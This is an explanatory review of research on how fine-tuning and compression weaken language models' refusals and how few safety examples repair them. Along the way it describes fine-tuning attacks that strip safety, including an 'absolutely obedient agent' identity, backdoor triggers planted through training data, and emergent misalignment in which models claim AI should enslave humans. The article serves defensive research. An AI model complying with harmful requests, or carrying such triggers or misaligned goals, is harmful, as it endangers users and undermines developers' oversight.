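# Recovering safety behaviour after model compression or fine-tuning with small in-domain data

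## What is lost, and how is it measured?

Chat assistants built on large language models are trained to refuse some requests. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines to help when asked how to rob a bank. Fine-tuning a model on a company's own data, or shrinking it to run on cheaper hardware, can weaken this behaviour, so that the altered model answers requests the original would have declined. Realignment is further training or editing that restores the behaviour. Researchers study how much safety data (risky requests paired with safe responses) realignment takes, and whether those examples have to resemble the setting in which refusal failed.

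### How a model learns to refuse

A language model starts by learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text. Developers teach it to decline harmful requests afterwards, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning: they collect requests with good answers and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. For a request x and an answer y, the training loss is

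$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the next token of the answer, given the request and the answer so far. Refusal needs no special term in this formula. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains, developers mix harmful requests paired with refusals into the ordinary examples, and a share of around 5% is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts.

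Many developers then train on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers, a separate reward model learns the ranking, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. According to *RISA* (2026), Direct Preference Optimization drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs. The resulting refusal behaviour is represented fairly simply inside the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which removing a single direction from a model's internal activations suppressed refusal, while adding it made the model refuse harmless requests as well. Later work found several such directions.

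### What fine-tuning and compression change

Fine-tuning a finished chat model for a new task uses the same loss on different data. If the new examples contain no refusals, the loss neither encourages nor discourages refusing, so any change in refusal behaviour is a side effect.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, limits the changes that fine-tuning can make to a model's weights. The method, from the paper *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices alongside a weight matrix, and adds their product to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because the model runs on the sum of the frozen weights and the trained product, its refusal behaviour can still change.

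Pruning removes parts of a model. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted whole layers from small chat models, choosing those that changed their input least. This criterion does not measure which abilities a layer supports, and refusal declined along with other abilities, though less than arithmetic did. A short fine-tuning run, known as healing, can then repair some of the damage. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, which introduces small rounding errors in nearly all of them. Measuring text quality can miss the resulting damage. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their originals and found nine in which refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality held steady or improved.

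Distillation differs from both because it uses a second network, a teacher whose outputs the student model learns to imitate. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three students on harmless instructions, giving equal weight to reference answers and to the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The students were chat models that already refused harmful requests, but all three became less safe on most tests.

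### The 2023 finding

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) prompted much of this research. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 (declines) to 5 (carries out the request in full), and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

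Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs, which cost under $0.20, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten pairs and to 80.0% with a hundred. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that had no harmful content but taught it to call itself an absolutely obedient agent raised its rate to 87.3%.

Besides these attacks, Qi and colleagues trained the models for one pass on ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs instructions with images.

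| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Longer training did not. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca gradually fell to 23.0% after five passes through the data, perhaps because an overfitted model also writes lower-quality harmful answers. The loss also varied by subject, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories.

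Later work confirmed and refined this finding on newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 variants. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the loss of refusal. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, whereas school maths problems (the GSM8K dataset) and medical exam questions mostly left it intact. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA. The result for maths data may not generalise, however. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial safety loss after LoRA training on GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which kept its refusals under Cao and colleagues' recipe of 1,600 examples.

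To find out what fine-tuning had removed, Cao and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each original model's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifier separated the two almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened. The fine-tuned models therefore still encoded whether a request was harmful, even when they complied with it. This does not prove that they use this information, but it makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation and suggests that a repair need not teach the distinction again.

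### Three different losses

A model that explains how to rob a bank has lost refusal. The request is plainly harmful, so the model should decline or steer towards something safe. Two other failures occur on harmless questions.

Fine-tuning can produce bad advice that is confined to a single subject. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on advice that is sound in its original context, such as telling scientists to preserve and share their research data. The models then gave similar advice where it was unsound, such as for an app's sensitive user data. A judge model rated 0.2–2.4% of answers to privacy questions as misaligned before training and 11.9–31.2% after. A general safety check would have missed this change, because none of the fine-tuned models exceeded 2% on eight open-ended questions that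 researchers commonly use to detect broad misalignment.

Emergent misalignment is the reverse pattern, in which narrow training causes broad damage. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's responses were misaligned (some asserted that AI should enslave humans), compared with none of the original model's. In a direct comparison, models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned.

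*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) narrows the definition by requiring that both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and that the change not come from lost ability. A model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify just because it gives more bad medical advice. The paper scores eight behaviours separately, because models with nearly the same overall rate misbehaved in different ways. If a repaired model answers fewer harmful requests, that is therefore evidence about refusal, but it does not show whether the other two losses have been repaired.

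### Counting harmful answers and needless refusals

The usual measure of lost refusal is the attack success rate (ASR), a term that treats each harmful test request as an attack. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}[\text{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)) = \text{unsafe}]$$

The model responds to every request in a set H of harmful requests, and a judge labels each response. The score is the share of responses labelled unsafe, so a lower score means a safer model.

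The measured loss of safety depends heavily on how responses are judged. The simplest method searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as harmful. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned for one pass on Alpaca, this method flagged 44.6% of its responses, while Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge gave 31.8% the top harm score. The phrase search wrongly classed instructions for attacking a website as safe because the response ended by calling such attacks illegal and unethical. It also wrongly flagged an article that found no link between vaccines and autism because nothing in the text resembled a refusal. Most recent work uses a language model as the judge.

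A judge can also grade severity, which gives a measure of judge-scored harmfulness. Qi and colleagues use a five-point scale on which a refusal scores 1, while *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). An average of 2 therefore means different things in the two papers.

The refusal rate measures how often a model refuses. It can't be calculated by subtracting ASR from 100%, because a model can also lecture, offer a safe alternative or produce nonsense. Nonsense matters especially after compression, since a model too damaged to form a sentence is harmless but not useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore reports coherent refusals, incoherent output and coherent harmful answers separately.

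Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Pham and colleagues measure it with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. ASR means little without over-refusal, because a useless model that refuses everything would have the best possible ASR. In a hypothetical test of ten harmful and ten harmless requests, Model A answers one harmful request and refuses one harmless one, so its ASR and over-refusal are both 10%. Model B refuses all twenty, so its ASR is 0% and its over-refusal is 100%.

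Dhoka and colleagues guard against this by averaging the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the answer rate on harmless ones. Model A scores 0.9 and Model B scores 0.5, as would a model that answered everything. A model can score 0.5 without distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones, so measuring the retained score from zero makes a damaged model look better than it is. One pruned Llama model kept 75% of its original score on this measure, but only 39% of the portion above 0.5.

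A safety score covers only the requests in its test set. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained three trigger words, plus 100 ordinary safety examples. The harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the standard test and 63.3% on the same requests with the trigger added.

### Four meanings of "in-domain"

Papers on repair often recommend in-domain safety data, but they do not all mean the same thing by "in-domain". Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to summarise patient notes in Portuguese, always with the same input template, and then finds that it answers dangerous requests. Safety examples could match the *topic* (risky medical questions), the *task* (requests to summarise harmful material), the *format* (any risky request in the hospital's template) or the *language* (any risky request in Portuguese). One example might match all four or only one.

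There is evidence that each kind of match can matter. For topic, Bakman and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated in the subject that paralleled the training data. For task, Cao and colleagues found that general instructions and maths problems affected refusal very differently. For format, Budathoki and colleagues distilled the same data with and without a chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and always tested with the template. On SORRY-Bench, the attack success rate (ASR) of a student from Google's Gemma family rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when training used the template, but only to 19.2% when it did not. Their Llama student's ASR on another test, HarmBench, rose a lot under both formats. For language, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that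 an attempt to transfer a teacher's refusals across languages made the students less safe.

### Safety data during fine-tuning, or after it

A developer who controls the fine-tuning run can mix safety examples into the task data to prevent the loss of refusal behaviour, rather than add them later to restore it. When Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Using 1,000 examples was therefore no better than using 250, and the rate stayed well above the original 5.5% in every case.

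The alternative is to train or edit a model again after it has lost its refusal behaviour. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) do this with a single safety example after fine-tuning. Such repairs do not require control of the original training run, but they can weaken the skill that fine-tuning taught, so a fair test measures task performance as well as safety.

The number of safety examples mixed into fine-tuning data is not comparable to the number used in a separate repair run. Pham and colleagues' smallest addition was 50 safety examples to 20,000 Alpaca examples, or about one in every 400 training examples. In a repair run on 50 safety examples alone, every update comes from safety data.

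## How many safety examples does a fine-tuned model need?

Published answers range from one example to about a thousand. The low figures come from repairing chat models after fine-tuning has damaged their safety behaviour, while the high ones come from mixing safety data into the fine-tuning itself, in some cases with models that had never learned to refuse.

### A few hundred examples in the mix

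Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave an early estimate in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, and later work still uses their method as a baseline. They took 2,000 questions from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, then used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction and write a safe response. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned three models (LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B) with LoRA for four passes through the data.

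Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores started to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a substantial reduction. General ability hardly changed, and the model's score on BoolQ, a reading-comprehension test, was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. However, the version trained on 2,000 safety examples was over-cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts with alarming wording. Safety examples written as questions gave less protection against harmful instructions than examples written as instructions.

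Bianchi and colleagues taught refusal to LLaMA and Falcon, which were base models without safety training. Their figure may therefore overstate how many examples a damaged chat model needs to recover refusal. They also left open whether the number grows with model size.

### One example after the damage

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues take chat models that already refuse harmful requests, damage this safety behaviour by fine-tuning, and then train the models on a single safety example. They choose the example from 256 harmful instructions, mostly from the collection Bianchi and colleagues used, paired with refusals generated by an undamaged Llama-2-7B-Chat.

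The choice is an optimisation problem with two levels. Let w be a list of zeros and ones that marks which of the 256 candidates to use, each candidate being a request x with its refusal y. The lower level starts from the fine-tuned model and trains it on the marked examples:

$$\theta_w = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{256} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The upper level looks for the w that gives the best repaired model:

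$$\min_{w}\; K_{\text{harm}}(p,\, r_w) + K_{\text{task}}(q,\, r_w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here p, q and r are the output probabilities of the original, fine-tuned and repaired models. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is averaged over harmful requests in the first term and task requests in the second. The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the original did, and the second is small if it handles the task as the fine-tuned model did. The last term is a penalty that stabilises the search. For a fixed number of examples, it can affect the choice only while the search allows fractional values of w, because it is otherwise constant.

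In the selected example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and tells the user to follow security guidelines. Zhang and colleagues trained on this example for ten passes, which made about ten updates to the weights. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this took 0.02 GPU-hours, a little over a minute. Although the model trains on only one example, the search for it also uses the other 255 candidates, a set of harmful requests, the task data and the original model.

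The first table shows the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of harmful instructions, as judged by a classifier. The original rate comes first, and each later column shows the rate before and after repair for one kind of fine-tuning data.

| ASR (%) | Original | 100 harmful examples | Database queries (SQL) | School maths (GSM8K) | Dialogue summaries | SQL plus 100 harmful examples |
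|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 → 0.0 | 18.5 → 0.0 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 30.9 → 0.0 | 96.7 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 34.5 → 17.0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 98.2 → 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 → 10.0 | 27.0 → 9.7 | 14.5 → 9.1 | 33.9 → 10.3 | 99.4 → 10.3 |

The second table gives task scores for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order. The maths score is accuracy, and the other scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

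| Task score (%) | SQL | School maths | Dialogue summaries | SQL plus 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4 → 98.3 → 98.3 | 76.7 → 84.9 → 84.9 | 42.5 → 71.3 → 71.3 | 26.4 → 97.3 → 97.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.8 → 85.6 → 85.4 | 28.5 → 51.5 → 51.2 | 39.5 → 62.4 → 62.4 | 12.8 → 85.3 → 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3 → 99.2 → 99.1 | 70.6 → 80.9 → 80.7 | 51.2 → 73.9 → 73.6 | 78.3 → 99.1 → 99.1 |

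Repair lowered no task score by more than 0.3 points. Every repaired model also ended with a lower ASR than the original, so the example made the models somewhat more likely to refuse than they had been at the start.

Repairing heavier damage did not require more data. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, the same repair brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.0% on Llama, 17.0% on Mistral and 10.6% on Qwen. It also worked on models in which the attacker had planted a hidden trigger. With the trigger present, ASR fell from 92.7% to 0.0% on Llama and from 82.4% to 18.2% on Mistral. Llama's ASR still returned to 0.0% when the harmful data included the repair example's question paired with a harmful answer. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten passes.

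For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten safety examples, the minimum the company's fine-tuning service accepts. These lowered ASR from 12.4% to 0.0% in the model trained on SQL and from 96.4% to 0.0% in the model trained on 100 harmful examples. Because the researchers couldn't test fewer than ten, this doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 needs more data than the open models. On the open models, examples beyond the first added little safety and noticeably lowered SQL performance.

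### Which single example?

Zhang and colleagues also compared refusals on different subjects. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 95.2%, and then repaired it with one example at a time.

| Subject of the single safety example | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| General (three versions) | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
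| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Child abuse content | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Broad refusals did best, although even the malware example removed more than four-fifths of the harmful answers. Each subject had only one example, so the exact wording may account for some of the differences. The test also covers all eleven subjects together, which favours examples that generalise. The table does not give results for each subject, so it is unclear whether the malware example was the best one for restoring refusals about malware, and therefore whether a narrow failure calls for in-domain data.

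A further experiment makes it seem less likely that the success comes from teaching models about particular harms. The researchers sampled 10,000 candidates from each of three public safety datasets and used their method to select one from each. In the example selected from Anthropic's human preference dataset, the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant says it does not understand. Although this is hardly a refusal, the example cut Llama 3.1's ASR from 95.5% to 0.0%, Mistral's from 98.5% to 19.6% and Qwen's from about 98% to 11.7%.

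If such a vague exchange works, the training may be strengthening a general tendency to refuse. Over-refusal is therefore the obvious thing to check, but the study did not measure it. Its safety tests, HEx-PHI and 520 prompts from AdvBench, contain only harmful requests. Its other tests cover the fine-tuned tasks, general knowledge (MMLU) and 80 open-ended questions (MT-Bench). Llama 2 scored 7.15 out of 10 on MT-Bench after SQL training and 7.16 after repair, so the repaired model does not refuse everything, but it may still refuse harmless requests that contain alarming wording.

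Two results hint that the repair may not restore the model's original judgement about what to refuse. In a variant that edits the weights directly, too strong a correction made the model reject harmless requests and do worse at its task. And when the researchers asked a repaired Llama 3.1 for help with a pipe bomb, its refusal ended by telling the user to follow safety guidelines, in nearly the same words that closed the training example. The low ASR is convincing evidence that the model stops complying with direct harmful requests, but weaker evidence that its original judgement has returned.

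### Choosing examples to mix in

Developers who mix safety data into fine-tuning usually draw it at random from a public dataset. Pham and colleagues tested whether selecting examples more carefully could reduce the number needed, using a pool of 2,483 examples from Bianchi and colleagues. A classifier sorted the pool by behaviour: refusals of harmful requests, safe but helpful answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary answers to harmless requests.

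The researchers added 50 safety examples, all of one type, to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and tested each type with ten random draws. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most and left helpfulness stable. Their best all-round method therefore uses only these refusals and draws equally from each category of harm, so that common subjects such as theft are not overrepresented.

The next table compares this method with random selection on Llama 2 7B. ASR is the attack success rate on harmful SALAD-Bench prompts that were reworded to get past a model's defences.

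| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | ASR, random | ASR, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

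Selecting safety examples instead of sampling them at random lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about seven percentage points at 100 or 150 examples, and by less than one at 500 or more. The number of examples had a much larger effect. Going from 50 random examples to 250 cut ASR by 36 points. Beyond 250, adding examples reduced ASR by less, while over-refusal kept rising. The paper's abstract reports a 41% cut in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but the matching result in its tables used 100 examples among 20,000, which is 0.5%.

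*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the one-shot repair) also takes into account how the model already responds. The researchers first gave three chat models a set of harmful prompts. They labelled a prompt "easy" if the model refused it and "hard" if the model answered unsafely. They then paired every prompt with the same stock refusal, so that only the prompts differed. Training on the hard prompts gave a lower ASR in all three models, which suggests that examples the model already handles well add little.

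DataRx turns this distinction into a continuous score. The researchers take 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers from another dataset, run them through the model, and average its internal activations at each layer to get a refusal centre and a compliance centre. The refusal score R of any request with its answer is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(h^l(d),\, C_r^l\right) - \cos\!\left(h^l(d),\, C_c^l\right)\right]$$

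where h is the activation at layer l, the two C terms are the refusal and compliance centres, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. For each candidate, the researchers also let the model write its own answer. They rank candidates by the refusal score of the dataset's answer minus that of the model's answer.

For example, one prompt asked how to deface Mount Rushmore. The dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's more compliant answer scored −0.10, a gap of 0.24, so the example ranked near the top. Another prompt asked how to rob the Louvre. The model's refusal was firmer than the dataset's (0.17 against 0.15), so that example ranked near the bottom.

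To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned the three models on seven ordinary tasks, from maths to translation, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 per run. The table shows ASR averaged over the seven tasks and three safety tests. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets, and "balanced refusals" is Pham and colleagues' method.

| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
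|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding none, probably because many of the dataset's answers are not refusals. In one low-ranked example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer starts to help. Pham and colleagues had used GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 3,000 BeaverTails answers as refusals, for around $0.70. The rewritten pairs gave a consistently lower ASR than random pairs labelled safe in the dataset.

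The comparison with random choice slightly overstates DataRx's advantage, because DataRx considers only refusals of harmful requests while the random draws include everything. Balanced refusals are a fairer baseline. On Llama 3 with BeaverTails, restricting the data to balanced refusals lowers ASR from 59.2% to 27.9%, and DataRx's ranking lowers it to 13.7%. With Aegis, the two methods are within three points of each other on every model. The size of the gain is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives DataRx's ASR on Llama 3 as 17.2% with BeaverTails and 5.5% with Aegis.

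The choice of dataset could matter more than the choice of examples within it. On Llama 3 and Mistral, random examples from Aegis beat the best selection from BeaverTails. Adding more examples did not make up for poor data. Raising the share of random BeaverTails examples in maths training made the models progressively less safe. A small amount of Aegis data cut ASR sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again.

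### The training method matters too

Each of these results depends on how the model learns from the examples. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares six training methods, first for damaging chat models and then for repairing them. Four of them, LoRA and its relatives QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, are supervised methods that train the model to imitate a given answer. The other two, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), train it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question.

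DPO was the most effective for repair overall. For a request x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

where the reference model is the damaged model before repair, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one, and the model does not have to copy the safe answer word for word. ORPO adds a similar comparison to the ordinary supervised loss, so it still rewards copying. The researchers suggest that copying ties the model to the surface wording of the safety data, while a comparison generalises better. This is a plausible interpretation, but they did not test it separately.

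However, DPO lowered Llama 3.1's scores on general tests more than the other methods did, and it was not the strongest repair for models damaged with LoRA or QLoRA, two common fine-tuning methods. Google's Gemma 2 had mostly resisted the attempts to damage it, but further safety training with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made the still-safe versions less safe.

The researchers drew the repair data from two public preference datasets, taking 950 examples in 19 categories from safe-rlhf and 500 in 10 categories from hh-rlhf. The larger set worked better. The researchers credit its size and wider coverage, but the two sets also differ in content, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

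With hh-rlhf, ORPO training lowered Llama 3.1's share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The one-shot result came from a very different test, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Even the undamaged Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of the 1,900 questions here, compared with 1.5% of those in HEx-PHI. Relative to that 35% baseline, 500 examples recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. The training examples also differ. A preferred answer in a preference dataset only has to be better than its alternative, whereas the one-shot example is a plain refusal or, in one case, a plain failure to help.

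The best repair used the fewest examples. It reused the 390 questions that had caused the damage, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, and safety recovered more than with either public dataset. This is an extreme case of in-domain data, and a defender who receives a damaged model from a stranger would not have those questions.

The same number of safety examples achieved less on a model that had already been damaged and repaired several times. Over five rounds of damage and repair with ORPO, Llama 3.1 gave a rising share of unsafe answers after being repaired with the safe-rlhf examples, and its general ability declined modestly.

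### Why repair and mixing need different amounts

A single safety example can have more effect than 50 partly because the 50 are diluted. Pham and colleagues train in batches of 128 examples, so nearly three-quarters of the batches in their smallest mix, which has 50 safety examples, contain none of them. Over three passes, the model sees safety examples 150 times in about 470 updates, which is little more than one batch's worth. The one-shot repair makes only about ten updates, but each one uses the safety example. The comparison is rough because the learning rates differ.

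The weight on each example can therefore matter as much as the number of examples. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained models on three tasks in a row and mixed the same 500 safety examples into each set of 5,000 task examples. Of the 500, 350 were refusals of harmful requests and 150 were helpful answers to harmless requests that looked risky. The researchers averaged the task loss and the safety loss separately before adding them, so the safety examples counted for far more than their one-in-eleven share of the data. On Mistral, ASR ended 51.1 points below that of the original model, but over-refusal rose by 53.4 points. When they instead used the same examples to keep the model's token scores close to the original's, without training on the supplied answers, ASR fell by 5.4 points and over-refusal rose by 5.1.

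It also matters when the safety data is added. If it is mixed into fine-tuning, the task data keeps moving the model away from its earlier behaviour while the safety data counteracts this. A repair after fine-tuning has no later task training to undo it. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs without safety data, much of the variation in ASR was associated with the last task in the sequence, which is consistent with the most recent training having an outsized influence. Zhang and colleagues' one-shot study compared the two approaches on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an ASR of 15.4% after SQL training. Lisa, a method that adds safety data during fine-tuning, reduced this to 12.0%, while training on one safety example afterwards reduced it to 0.0%.

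The starting model also matters. When Pham and colleagues mixed 100 random safety examples into Alpaca, the base version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80 and the chat version 0.83. A chat model already has refusal behaviour that a repair can draw on. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights with no further training.

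Mixing safety data into the task data protects the new skill better than a separate repair run, because the model keeps training on task examples throughout. In Zhang and colleagues' DataRx experiments, adding safety data generally changed task accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. A repair run on safety data alone includes no task examples to maintain the skill, which may be why SQL performance fell when the one-shot team used more than one safety example.

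## Why can so few examples be enough?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their one-shot repair works because restoring refusal means moving a model's billions of weights in only a few directions, and that almost any broad refusal example moves them in those same directions. If so, one example would teach the model most of what a whole safety dataset would. Other groups have built repairs on similar ideas, and their results help to test this explanation.

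### The gradient of one refusal

Training on an example starts from its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The model then takes a small step that lowers the loss. For a single weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix G of the same shape, and singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple patterns:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

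Each pattern changes the layer's output along one direction, u, by an amount that depends on how far the input points along another direction, v. The singular value σ is the pattern's strength, and the strongest pattern comes first. The cumulative energy ratio is the share of the gradient's total squared size that the k strongest patterns hold:

$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2}$$

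Suppose a small gradient has singular values 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 50. The strongest pattern accounts for 36/50, or 72%, of the energy, and the top two together account for 45/50, or 90%. An update that used only those two patterns would be close to the full one.

Zhang and colleagues report these ratios for safety gradients:

| Patterns kept (k) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
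|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger attention matrices in Llama 3.1 8B allow up to 4,096 patterns, and just 20 of them, fewer than 0.5%, account for 92% of the energy.

However, some of this concentration is unavoidable. In a linear layer, each token of the training text adds one pattern to the gradient, so a text of 40 tokens can't produce more than 40, whatever its subject. The table doesn't show that refusal is unusually simple, because it has no column for a maths or SQL example of similar length.

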